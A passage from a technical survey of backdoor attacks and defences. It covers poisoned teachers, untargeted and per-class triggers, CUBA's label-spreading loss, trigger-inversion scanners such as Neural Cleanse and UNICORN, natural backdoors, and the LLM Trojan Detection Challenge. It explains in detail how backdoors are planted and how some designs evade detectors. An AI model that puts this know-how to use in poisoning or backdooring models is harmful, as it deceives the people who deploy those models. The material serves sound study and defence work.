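| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 94.2 | 74.1% and 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, poisoning the teacher raised ADBA's success rate by only 3.2 points and lowered the teacher's accuracy by almost 17 points. For one student, the poisoning even reduced the trigger's success rate, from 95.6% when the student learned from a clean teacher to 91.6% when it learned from the poisoned one. An attacker would have done better to use the perturbation without poisoning the teacher.

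ADBA's difference of 88.9 points on ImageNet-50 overstates the trigger's effect. By Wang and Zhao's own measure, adding the trigger to images raised the share that the poisoned teacher gave the target label by only 17.6 points. The teacher must therefore have given that label to roughly seven in ten images without the trigger, and it classified only 27.3% of ordinary images correctly. A clean-model control can't reveal this, so a researcher also has to run the poisoned model without the trigger. This is another reason for requiring that the poisoned model stay accurate on clean images.

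ADBA's code was not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version, and they limited the trigger more tightly than the original evaluation did. They were also promoting a rival method. Their results are convincing evidence that the control can change how we judge an attack, but weaker evidence about ADBA as its inventors ran it.

Wang and Zhao explain SCAR differently. This attack is meant to stay dormant in the teacher and become active in the student. In a simplified version, the trigger worked on students for 61% to 69% of images once its size limit reached 24 on the 255-point pixel scale. At that limit, it also raised the share of images that a clean teacher gave the target label by 88 percentage points. They conclude that the attack had trained the teacher to ignore an ordinary universal perturbation, and that the students hadn't inherited this resistance. When they substituted a weak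 trigger, success on the students fell to about 2%.

Subtracting the clean model's success rate can understate a backdoor. If a trigger already succeeds on 94.4% of images with the clean model, poisoning can add at most 5.6 points, however well the poisoned model has learned to respond to the trigger. A small difference therefore doesn't demonstrate a backdoor, but it doesn't rule one out either. Weakening the trigger lowers the clean model's rate, so any effect of poisoning is easier to measure. In Wang and Zhao's version of ADBA, a heavy penalty on the trigger's size removed its effect on the clean teacher, and success on the poisoned teacher then dropped to 8.1%, which suggests that the poisoning had contributed little.

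The opposite error is also possible, because a perturbation can help a backdoor without changing many labels alone. When Wang and Zhao loosened their limits on ImageNet-50, the trigger's success rose from 7.1% to 21.9% on the clean teacher, but from 42.8% to 88.8% on students of the poisoned teacher with one distillation method. Subtraction counts the whole remaining difference as the backdoor's effect, although the stronger push towards the target evidently made the backdoor easier to pass on.

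To separate these contributions, a researcher can repeat the poisoned training with a pattern that was not computed from a model. Liao and colleagues' fixed pattern served this purpose, and Wang and Zhao used a plain white square. On CIFAR-10, adding the square to images made a clean teacher choose the target label only 0.6 percentage points more often. After poisoned training, the square succeeded on 98.5% of images for the teacher and on 75% to 91% for the students, depending on the distillation method. The computed trigger succeeded on 97% to 99% for the same type of student, so computing the trigger helped, but the results for the white square show that training could supply most of the effect.

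## Backdoors that have no single target label

Attackers usually give every poisoned picture the same false label, but they can also choose the label according to the picture's class or the trigger, or at random. Researchers have trained working backdoors in each of these ways, so the definition of a backdoor can't require a single target label.

### Every class moves to the next

Gu and colleagues marked handwritten digits and labelled each one with the next digit, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. This is an all-to-all backdoor, because every class is both a source and a target. The backdoored network had an error rate of 0.56% on marked test digits, measured against the shifted labels, and 0.48% on unmarked ones. A network trained without the backdoor had an error rate of 0.50% on unmarked digits.

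The network has to recognise a 3 before it can output "4", so the trigger can't just override the image. Gu and colleagues describe a hypothetical design in which detecting the trigger switches the network to a second copy of the classifier with shifted labels. A network that worked this way would misread marked digits about as often as unmarked ones, which fits the error rates.

The useful measure for this attack is how often the output matches the shifted label. The two usual measures describe it poorly. The fooling rate is about 99%, but the attack success rate for any one digit is only about 10%. Under Gu and colleagues' definitions, the attack is targeted, since their example of a targeted attack is one that swaps two labels.

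*UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting such backdoors, defines a backdoor more generally as a trigger and a set of pairs (s, t), where the trigger sends source class s to another class t. Each source class can appear in only one pair. With K classes, the attacker can leave each class alone or send it to one of K − 1 others, which gives K^K − 1 possible backdoors after excluding the case where every class is left alone. For ten classes that is almost ten billion, and only ten of them send all the other classes to a single target.

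### Choosing the label at the time of the attack

Someone who poisons a dataset scraped from the web may not yet know which label they will want the model to predict. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) gave every class its own trigger in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, so the attacker can pick a label later by adding the matching trigger to an input. "Universal" here means the attacker can target any label.

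To build the triggers, the attacker runs sample images through an existing model and reduces its internal representation of each image to 30 numbers that separate the classes well. For each number, a class gets a 1 if its average is above the average of all classes and a 0 otherwise. The attacker can add this 30-bit code to a picture as a grid of black and white squares that covers 3.8% of it. Similar classes share many bits, so a poisoned picture for "lynx" should also help the model learn the trigger for "tabby cat".

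The table compares these codes with random patterns, one per class. Success rates are averages over all target classes.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Poisoned images per class | Success with codes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
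| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The codes help when the attacker can poison only a few pictures per class, but with eight per class, random patterns did better. The researchers attribute this to the code length, since 30 bits don't distinguish all 1,000 classes. But 30 bits were enough for 99.73% success with 2,000 classes, so length can't be the whole reason. For the larger problems, they used a different model, CLIP, to build the codes, and it may have separated the classes better.

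In the 2024 conference version, Schneider and colleagues still describe the attack as controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data. "Controlling" is a strong word for the 47.31% success rate in the preprint, although random guessing would succeed less than 0.02% of the time.

They also tested whether poisoning some classes makes others easier to attack. They poisoned one picture in each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned pictures in the other 900. As that number grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. The rate still reached 67.7% when the additional poison was confined to another 100 classes, so guarding the pictures of one important class is not enough to protect it.

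*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) trains a generator to produce a faint trigger for whichever label the attacker requests. Wu and Zhang point out that each trigger still has exactly one label, and regard the attack as several ordinary backdoors in one model. Gao and colleagues had already listed attacks with several triggers and several labels as a variant of the ordinary backdoor. That is a fair description of each trigger, but the model as a whole has no single target label, and the transfer between classes shows that its backdoors are not independent.

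Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the visible grids with faint noise and report success rates of up to 91.3% on 1,000 classes with 0.16% of the data poisoned. Their default limit allows a typical pixel change of about 8 on the 255-point scale. They compute the noise by lowering a clean model's loss for each target label, as in a targeted universal search. Measuring how much of the 91.3% comes from the poisoning therefore requires testing the noise on a clean model.

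### Shifted labels and random labels

A backdoor described as "untargeted" can still follow a rule that fully determines each wrong label. In *BadBone*, the victim adapts a model to a new task by adding a learned border of pixels to each image, leaving the model itself unchanged. One of the paper's two untargeted labelling schemes uses random wrong labels. The other changes label y to y + 1 mod N, where N is the number of classes. This is the all-to-all shift of 2017, so an attacker who knows an image's true class also knows the intended output.

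The main untargeted results in *BadBone* all use this shift, and between 92.4% and 97.8% of marked images were misclassified. The measure counts any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't show how many images received the intended label.

Random labels worked less well than shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, one network misclassified 65.1% of marked images when the poisoned labels were random, compared with 92.4% when they were shifted. This is likely because shifting gives every marked cat the same false label, so the poisoned images reinforce one another, while random labels spread marked cats across nine different classes.

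In the random version, the trigger raised the poisoned model's error rate by about 47 percentage points, from 18.2% on ordinary images. The trigger looks almost useless when the comparison is with a clean model, which already misclassified 50.9% of the marked images, but the poisoned model had also trained on the victim's task and was much more accurate on ordinary images.

A backdoor can also be designed to produce unpredictable labels. In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) designed one to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. The owner marks some pictures before releasing the dataset, then checks whether the mark lowers a suspect model's confidence in the correct label. If all marked pictures had the same false label, anybody who learned the mark could use it to force that label. Li and colleagues therefore give each marked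 picture a random label from the full list, which is occasionally the correct one.

The score measures the spread of labels separately for each true class. Let P⁽ʲ⁾ be the shares of class-j images that receive each label. The score is the entropy of P⁽ʲ⁾, averaged over the images. It is zero if all the images of each class receive the same label, and highest if each class spreads evenly over all labels. The all-to-all shift would therefore score close to zero, even though it uses every label.

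### Training for an even spread

Wu and Zhang's CUBA ("controlled untargeted backdoor attack") trains a model to spread marked images evenly over a set of wrong labels. The full-range version uses every wrong label, and the narrow-range version uses a few classes close to the true one. A second network, trained alongside the classifier, adds the trigger as a faint change that varies from image to image.

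Training a backdoor only to push marked images away from their true label doesn't spread them evenly across the wrong labels. When Wu and Zhang tested an earlier untargeted backdoor of this kind, by Xue and colleagues, 890 of 1,000 marked images from one class received the same wrong label. They suggest that the model learns a shortcut, moving images to the nearest other class. Untargeted universal perturbations tend to concentrate images in a similar way.

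CUBA uses a different loss. Training normally represents the correct label as a list with a 1 for that label and a 0 for every other, called a one-hot label. Wu and Zhang flip the list for marked images, so the correct label has a 0 and every wrong label has a 1. The loss becomes

L = −Σ_{t ≠ y} log p_t,

where y is the true label and p_t is the probability of label t. Any wrong label with a very low probability makes this loss large. Suppose the labels are "cat", "lynx", "dog" and "doormat", and the picture shows a cat. If the three wrong labels have a probability of one third each, the loss is about 3.3. If "lynx" has 0.97 and the other labels have 0.01 each, it is about 9.2.

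Before computing the probabilities, they also divide the network's vector of scores by its Euclidean length, which they call logit normalization. This stops the network from becoming more confident just by scaling up all its scores. After the division, two scores can differ by at most √2, so at a temperature of 1, no label can be more than about four times as probable as another.

Even so, a low loss doesn't guarantee an even spread, because the classifier returns only the label with the highest score. If "lynx" had a probability of 0.34 on every marked cat and the other two wrong labels had 0.33 each, the loss would be almost as low as possible, yet the classifier would label every marked cat "lynx". Wu and Zhang therefore had to count the labels the classifier returned.

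Their dispersibility score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the labels' shares, so a perfectly even spread scores 100%. The table gives the full-range results. The last two columns are calculated from the score's definition.

| Dataset and number of labels | Marked images misclassified | Dispersibility score | Score if one label received everything | Most that one label could have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
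| Handwritten digits, 10 | 99.99% | 90.7% | 70% | 38% |
| German traffic signs, 43 | 99.94% | 98.5% | 85% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 99.79% | 92.7% | 70% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 98.84% | 97.1% | 90% | 30% |

Even with a score of 97.1%, one of the 100 labels could have received 30% of the images. The labels clearly spread far more than in the earlier attack, which scored 73.3% on ten labels, but the scores don't establish that they spread uniformly. The narrow-range results are more convincing, because with two permitted labels on CIFAR-10, the score of 98.4% means the split was no more uneven than 52 to 48.

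The definition also doesn't specify whether to compute the shares within each true class or over all images together. Over all images, an all-to-all shift would score nearly 100%. Li and colleagues' entropy avoids this problem.

The full-range attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point on each of the four datasets. Spreading the labels also makes a backdoor harder to detect with methods that look for one label shared by all marked inputs.

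### The comparison with universal perturbations

Wu and Zhang compare targeted backdoors, CUBA and universal perturbations in eight respects. The last column of the table assesses each row.

| | Targeted backdoor | CUBA | Universal perturbation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of attack | Training | Training | Inference | Right, though backdoors also need the trigger at inference |
| Changes the model | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
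| Trigger | Controllable | Controllable | Fixed but uncontrollable | Mostly right |
| Scope | Single target | Controlled random | Uncontrolled random | Wrong as a general claim |
| Stealth | High | High | Limited | Unsupported |
| Persistence | Permanent | Permanent | Temporary | Overstated |
| Success rate | Higher | High | Moderate | Plausible, but not measured |
| Control | Fine | Medium | Coarse | Repeats the error about scope |

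The row on triggers is mostly right that a backdoor attacker can choose the pattern, while a universal attack finds it by search. CUBA is an exception because a network generates its trigger.

The row on scope omits universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label, the dominant labels that untargeted perturbations produce, and all-to-all backdoors, which have many targets and no randomness. The row on control is also incomplete, because some universal searches let the attacker choose both the source class and the target.

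Wu and Zhang's claim that universal perturbations are typically visible is doubtful. Visibility depends on the cap the attacker accepts, which can be the same for a backdoor and a universal perturbation. Liao and colleagues borrowed the universal perturbation method because its perturbations were faint, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the universal perturbation as small. Wu and Zhang show examples of their own marked images but none with a universal perturbation. If stealth also includes leaving no trace in the model, the universal perturbation has the advantage because it doesn't alter the weights.

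Later training can weaken a backdoor, so "permanent" is too strong a word for it. When Wu and Zhang applied a defence that retrains the model under the guidance of a second network, CUBA's success rate fell to 66.9% after ten passes, although accuracy on ordinary images also dropped to 77.3%. They also say that a universal perturbation may have to be applied repeatedly, but a backdoor trigger has to be applied repeatedly too.

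They are probably right that training raises success rates, at least for faint patterns. But they tested no universal perturbations, and they counted any wrong label as a success for the full-range attack. Untargeted universal perturbations have reached 98% success on some networks by a similar standard.

### What an untargeted backdoor gives up

Wu and Zhang concede that a purely untargeted backdoor is "self-weakening", because the choice of label is what makes backdoors so powerful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also consider targeted attacks more powerful, since they force a chosen label while the model stays accurate on normal data. CUBA's results show that a model can stay accurate under an untargeted attack too, though the attacker loses the choice of label.

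How much an attacker gives up by not having a single target label depends on which errors are harmful. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, and ten of the 42 wrong labels for a stop sign would make a car drive on. A backdoor that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels would produce a dangerous error only about 24% of the time, while a targeted backdoor could do so almost every time. Restricting the spread to those ten labels would remove this disadvantage. The choice of wrong label doesn't matter to somebody who only wants a service to fail, and a dataset owner who plants a watermark prefers not to be able to choose it.

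The objection is stronger when the alternative is a universal perturbation, which can also cause unspecified errors without anyone tampering with the training. An untargeted backdoor still lets the attacker choose any pattern and, under a tight cap, probably succeeds more often. Whether that justifies the extra work depends on how easily the attacker can interfere with training. The objection concerns how useful an untargeted backdoor is, not whether it counts as a backdoor.

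### A rule instead of a label

These cases suggest that a backdoor attacker fixes a rule from marked inputs to outputs, and that a single target label is the simplest such rule. For a marked input whose true class is y, the rules are:

| Backdoor | Output the attacker specifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Single target | t | Nothing |
| All-to-all shift | The class after y | Nothing |
| One trigger per class | The class that belongs to the trigger | Nothing, once the attacker picks the trigger |
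| Narrow-range CUBA | A label from a chosen set | Which label in the set |
| Full-range CUBA, random wrong labels | Any label except y | Which wrong label |

The proposal is close to Gu and colleagues' original definition, in which a poisoned model gives an input x containing the trigger the label l(x), where l can be any function that disagrees with the honestly trained model. With a single target label, l is constant. This case is the simplest in that the model only has to detect the trigger, whereas an all-to-all shift also requires it to recognise the input's class.

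A rule can describe a backdoor that assigns random labels only if the rule may permit several outputs. The attacker specifies only which labels are permitted and how evenly to use them. The success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger whose output the rule permits. For random-label backdoors, a researcher also has to measure how evenly the outputs are spread across the permitted labels.

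A model can also learn a different rule from the one the attacker specifies. Xue and colleagues' attack allowed any wrong label, yet the model assigned the same label to 89% of one class. The attack was still untargeted, because nobody had chosen that label beforehand, though its result resembled that of a targeted attack. The proposal therefore works as a description of what the attacker specifies, but only testing can show what the model does.

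A trigger is a backdoor if somebody trained the model to follow the trigger's rule for changing labels. The rule alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a universal perturbation. The original universal search succeeds when the model outputs any label except the current one, and the targeted version succeeds when the model outputs a chosen label t.

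## Searching a model for a trigger nobody has disclosed

Someone who buys a trained classifier usually can't inspect the training data, and a supplier who planted a backdoor won't disclose the trigger or the target label. But the buyer has the weights, and can use them to check for a backdoor by trigger inversion, which means searching for an input pattern that sends clean inputs to a given label. An attacker runs the same search to find a targeted universal trigger, except that the buyer doesn't know which label to target.

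A targeted loss requires a target label t, and an untargeted loss doesn't steer the search towards any particular label. The defender therefore runs one targeted search for every label the model can output. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, that means 43 searches, of which at most a few aim at a planted target. The others provide a baseline for pattern size, because a pattern that covers 5% of the image may be unusually small for one network and ordinary for another.

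### Mask, pattern and penalty

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The marked image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. With a mask value of 0.25, a pixel value of 100 and a pattern value of 200 give 125.

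For each label t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images, where |m| is the sum of all the mask values. A solid 4 × 4 square has |m| = 16. The weight λ determines how heavily size counts, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images reach t. A universal perturbation search fixes the size and reports the success rate. Here the success rate is nearly fixed, so the size becomes the result, and the defender gets one number per label.

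If somebody planted a trigger T for the label t, that trigger is itself a candidate solution. Let δ_t be the size of the smallest mask that sends images of every class to t. Wang and colleagues expect that

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other label i.

The left-hand inequality follows almost from the definitions, provided that the planted trigger works on nearly all images. The right-hand one rests on the empirical assumption, which may not hold, that no compact pattern flips images to a label without a backdoor.

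On a network that recognises 1,283 faces, searching for a trigger took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. For the largest models, a full analysis could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten steps. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping early and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels, plus 100 random ones for comparison.

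### Ten masks and one outlier

Wang and colleagues identify unusually small masks using the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the mask sizes' distances from the median size. Suppose a ten-label model gives masks of size 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20. The median size is 99, and the median distance from it is 4. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 5.9. Each label's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from 99 divided by 5.9.

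| Mask size | 20 | 90 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 103 | 105 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 99 | 79 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Anomaly index | 13.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Only the last label qualifies, with an index of about 13. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation to about 25.

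In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had a label with an index above 3, and none of their clean counterparts had a label with an index above 2. Wang and colleagues wrongly interpret an index above 3 as a probability of over 99.7% that the model is infected. The 99.7% is the share of clean labels whose mask sizes would lie within three deviations of the centre if those sizes followed a normal distribution, so it doesn't measure how likely an infection is.

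The threshold of 2 also produces more false alarms as the number of labels grows. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels fall more than two deviations below the centre. For the network with 1,283 faces, that would be about 29 labels. The method wrongly flagged 23 labels on that network, along with the correct one.

### What the recovered pattern has in common with the planted one

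Finding a small mask shows that a compact pattern sends nearly all the tested images to the target label. Anyone can check this on fresh images, and it is a reason not to deploy the model as it is. The mask does not show whether somebody planted the weakness, or whether the recovered pattern is the one they used.

Wang and colleagues could answer the question about the pattern because they knew the planted triggers. They had poisoned four of the models themselves, using a white square as the trigger. The other two models came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to activate particular neurons and then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target label.

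| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | Same |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | Same |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | Same |
| Public figures' faces | 576 | 171.1 | Same |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | Different |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | Different |

Every recovered pattern worked at least 97.5% of the time, but on the Trojan models it looked different from the planted trigger, sat elsewhere in the image and was six to eleven times smaller. Even on the other four models, some pixels were missing or had the wrong colour. This is partly because the size penalty removes any part of the trigger that the model doesn't need. A network also may not learn the exact shape and colour it was shown, so the pattern that works best can differ from the planted one.

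A repair that stops the recovered trigger may not stop the planted one. To disable the backdoor, Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. In the traffic-sign model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer stopped both triggers. In the Trojan model with the square, the same treatment reduced the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so testing only the recovered pattern would have missed the remaining backdoor.

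Retraining worked better. They added the recovered pattern to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. After that, no planted trigger succeeded more than 6.7% of the time. On the four models whose triggers were white squares, retraining on clean images alone left the trigger working at least 93% of the time, so the recovered pattern was essential for those models even though it was an imperfect copy of the trigger.

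### Compact patterns that nobody planted

The assumption that untouched labels have no compact patterns is often wrong. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 presumably clean models from public repositories, mostly image and text classifiers. It reports 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a pattern that acts like a backdoor trigger on a clean model.

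A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, made one clean VGG-16 network assign the same label to 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A planted trigger in a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image, so judging by trigger size alone would have made the clean model look more suspicious. On a clean sentiment model, the single word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the test samples in two collections of film reviews.

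The total of 315 depends on the study's broad definition of a backdoor. A transformation counts if it flips most inputs to a chosen label, the model is otherwise accurate, and a person would still classify the altered input as before. The transformation may affect only one source class, and it may be a fixed function that draws a different patch on each image. One such function made a clean network classify every cat image as a bird. The total would be lower if "backdoor" meant only a single fixed pattern that works on all classes.

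Scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. This helps explain how Neural Cleanse could pass clean models that very probably contained natural backdoors. Its outlier test compares labels with one another, so if several have equally small masks, none stands out. The searches can also miss small patterns.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace such misses to multiplying the mask by the pattern, which gives the loss many local minima where a search can get stuck. They looked for a pattern that would make a clean ImageNet model label loggerhead turtles "kangaroo". The Neural Cleanse search found one that altered 27,000 pixels, over half the picture, and worked on 14 of 50 new turtle pictures. Their own search, which optimises the pixel changes directly, found one that altered 822 pixels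 and worked on 35 of 50. The sample is small, but the difference in pattern size is large.

A large mask is weak evidence that a label is safe, since a better search might shrink it. But better searches also find smaller patterns on clean models, and a defender looking for tampering could mistake one of these for a backdoor and wrongly accuse the supplier.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* attributes natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Tao and colleagues give the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training picture, so the model learns to identify them by the glasses alone. A defender who only wants a safe model can treat natural and planted patterns alike. Retraining on the discovered patterns removed the vulnerabilities studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. To show that someone tampered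 with the model, the defender needs other evidence, such as poisoned training examples or a comparison with a model trained honestly on the same data.

### Triggers of the wrong shape

The mask-and-pattern formula assumes a small, fixed patch of pixels that sends every class to one label. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when each part of that assumption fails:

- On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, the test missed white squares larger than 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image, because the recovered mask was then as large as those for clean labels.
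- When they planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 signs, the outlier test became unreliable, although the searches still recovered each trigger.
- When nine triggers led to the same label, each run found only one. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought all nine below 5%.
- A trigger for one source class needs a search for each pair of source and target, which for 43 signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

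Backdoors with no single target label fit the formula even worse. In an all-to-all shift, for example, the planted pattern sends only one class to each label.

Some triggers aren't patches at all. An attacker can use a photo filter or a slight warping of the picture as the trigger, in which case the pixel changes differ from image to image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, handle this by letting the search choose the space in which to apply the mask. A function φ converts the image to another representation, the mask and pattern act there, and the inverse function converts the result back:

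x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses two small neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse, and trains them together with the mask and the pattern. It still runs the search for every label.

A search this flexible can easily find a transformation that fools the model without using any backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a condition on the model's internal activations. It takes a tenth of the activations from a marked image and the rest from a different, clean image, and requires the model to classify the combination as t. This assumes that a planted trigger overrides everything else in the picture. But universal perturbations aimed at a label can also dominate the images they are added to, so the condition probably doesn't exclude every natural backdoor.

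Across eight kinds of attack, the patterns UNICORN recovered succeeded 95.6% of the time on average. This rate measures how well a pattern elicits the target label, and a pattern of the wrong form can also have a high rate. The defender recovers the best pattern among those the formula allows, so every result depends on an assumption about the trigger's form. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, lists the same weaknesses after years of trials. It describes trigger inversion as quite effective in the scenarios that suit it, which covered more than half of the programme's datasets, but warns that the method assumes a small, consistent trigger.

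### Starting from a universal perturbation

A search can also go wrong because of where it starts. Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that it then mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the pattern. It may also settle on a natural feature of the target class, such as an aeroplane's wings, instead of the trigger.

Their method, Universal Soldier, first computes a targeted universal perturbation for each label, adapting the 2017 algorithm much as Liao and colleagues did. It needs only about 300 images and stops at a modest success rate. It then splits the result into a mask and a pattern and refines both with a loss that favors classification as t, similarity to the original image, and a small mask.

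Starting the refinement from the universal search's result may help because that search adds up short steps that move real images towards t. If a backdoor has created a shortcut to t from every class, these steps will tend to follow it, so the refinement starts near the shortcut. On one backdoored network, the final pattern for the backdoor's target label had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other labels.

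| Backdoored models | Neural Cleanse detected | Universal Soldier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Fixed patch, ten ImageNet classes | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Latent Backdoor (also a patch), CIFAR-10 | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trigger that varies with the image, CIFAR-10 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Both methods also classified all 65 clean models as clean. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about one in five clean ten-label models would have a label below the threshold by chance, so this result is better than expected under that assumption.

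The improvement is small for ordinary patches. The result in the last row is more striking, although it covers only 15 models and one attack. Universal Soldier identified the right target label every time, even though that attack's trigger changes with every image and no fixed pattern can copy it. A defender can therefore identify the target from a pattern the attacker never used.

Xu and colleagues also report that their method takes 267 seconds per ImageNet model, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse. They suggest computing the universal perturbation once and reusing it for similar networks. That would reduce computation, but a perturbation from another network can't contain information about the backdoor in the network being tested. The refinement would have to find the shortcut without that information, which was the reason for using the method.

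### Other patterns for the same backdoor

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing from such mismatches that a backdoored model responds to many patterns besides the planted one, so neutralising one trigger leaves the backdoor in place.

They first estimate how the planted trigger changes the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before the final layer. If μ_clean is the average list for clean images and μ_trig the average for the same images with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

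d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

For a new image, they then search for a small change that both raises the probability of the target label and moves the features along d. They call this change an alternative trigger.

On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN reduced the planted triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, but alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. After another repair, NAD, alternative triggers worked on 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that alternative triggers exceed 90% after defences, but their results for these two repairs don't support that. In another test, they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on alternative triggers with the correct labels, and alternative triggers then had success rates above 95% for three of four kinds of backdoor.

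The theoretical argument assumes that a planted trigger still works after someone adds a little noise to the marked image. This is reasonable, because an attacker wants the trigger to survive compression and resizing, but it only guarantees that near copies of the trigger work. To explain why quite different patterns would also work, Abad and colleagues argue that a network compresses its input, so many different pixel changes can produce the same shift along d. This argument is plausible, but it is closer to an interpretation than to the proof they announce.

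Two inconsistent definitions of the "backdoor region" also weaken the argument. One covers only part of the set of features that the final layer labels t, and the other covers the whole set. Under the wider definition, the region also includes ordinary photographs of class t, and any attack that succeeds in producing label t reaches it automatically.

Another problem is that Abad and colleagues compute a new pattern for each image, which attackers have long been able to do on clean models. Some of the 74% to 87% may therefore come from this weakness, which neither repair was meant to remove. Running the same targeted attack on a clean network would help show how much. Abad and colleagues tested the planted triggers on clean models and found success near chance, but they report no such test for the alternative triggers.

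They rely on the direction d to tell the two weaknesses apart. But the search rewards movement along d, so finding such movement afterwards is partly a product of the method. Movement along d also raises the score for t, and anything else that raises this score is likely to move the features partly along d. Their best evidence about d comes from a separate test, in which they shifted the features of 100 clean images along it and the average probability of the target rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. This shows that the direction controls the label, but not that an alternative trigger succeeds because of the poisoning.

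Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a single alternative pattern effective on many images would be the strongest evidence for their view, and leave the search for one to future work. The Trojan model in *Neural Cleanse* already comes close to providing that evidence. One fixed pattern, which differed from the planted trigger in position and appearance, worked on nearly all images and also activated the neurons most associated with the backdoor. After that pattern was disabled, the planted trigger still largely worked. Together with the newer experiments, this result strengthens the case for the practical warning.

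### Working triggers and true triggers in language models

A language model can produce any text, so a defender can't run one search per possible output. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 avoided this problem by giving contestants the target outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers trained models to produce 100 harmful strings, each in response to ten different trigger texts. Contestants received the triggers for 20 of the strings and had to reconstruct those for the other 80. Many used methods derived from Wallace and colleagues' search for universal adversarial triggers.

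The organisers scored two things separately. Both scores use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share.

- The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the model's output with the target string. It is high if the proposed trigger works.
- Recall compares the proposed triggers with the planted ones. For each planted trigger it takes the most similar proposal, and then averages these similarities.

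If the planted trigger is a sentence about nature and culture, and a contestant submits gibberish that makes the model produce exactly the right output, REASR is 1 but recall is close to 0. Measuring both on the same submissions shows this difference, which can also occur with image classifiers.

Contestants found it much easier to achieve a high REASR than a high recall. The best methods reached a recall of about 0.16, which Maloyan and colleagues compare to picking random sentences similar to the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant in the challenge, puts the best recall at about 0.17 and the random baseline at 0.14, which comes from accidental overlaps in wording. By this measure, the searches recovered almost nothing of the triggers the organisers had planted, even though contestants knew the targets.

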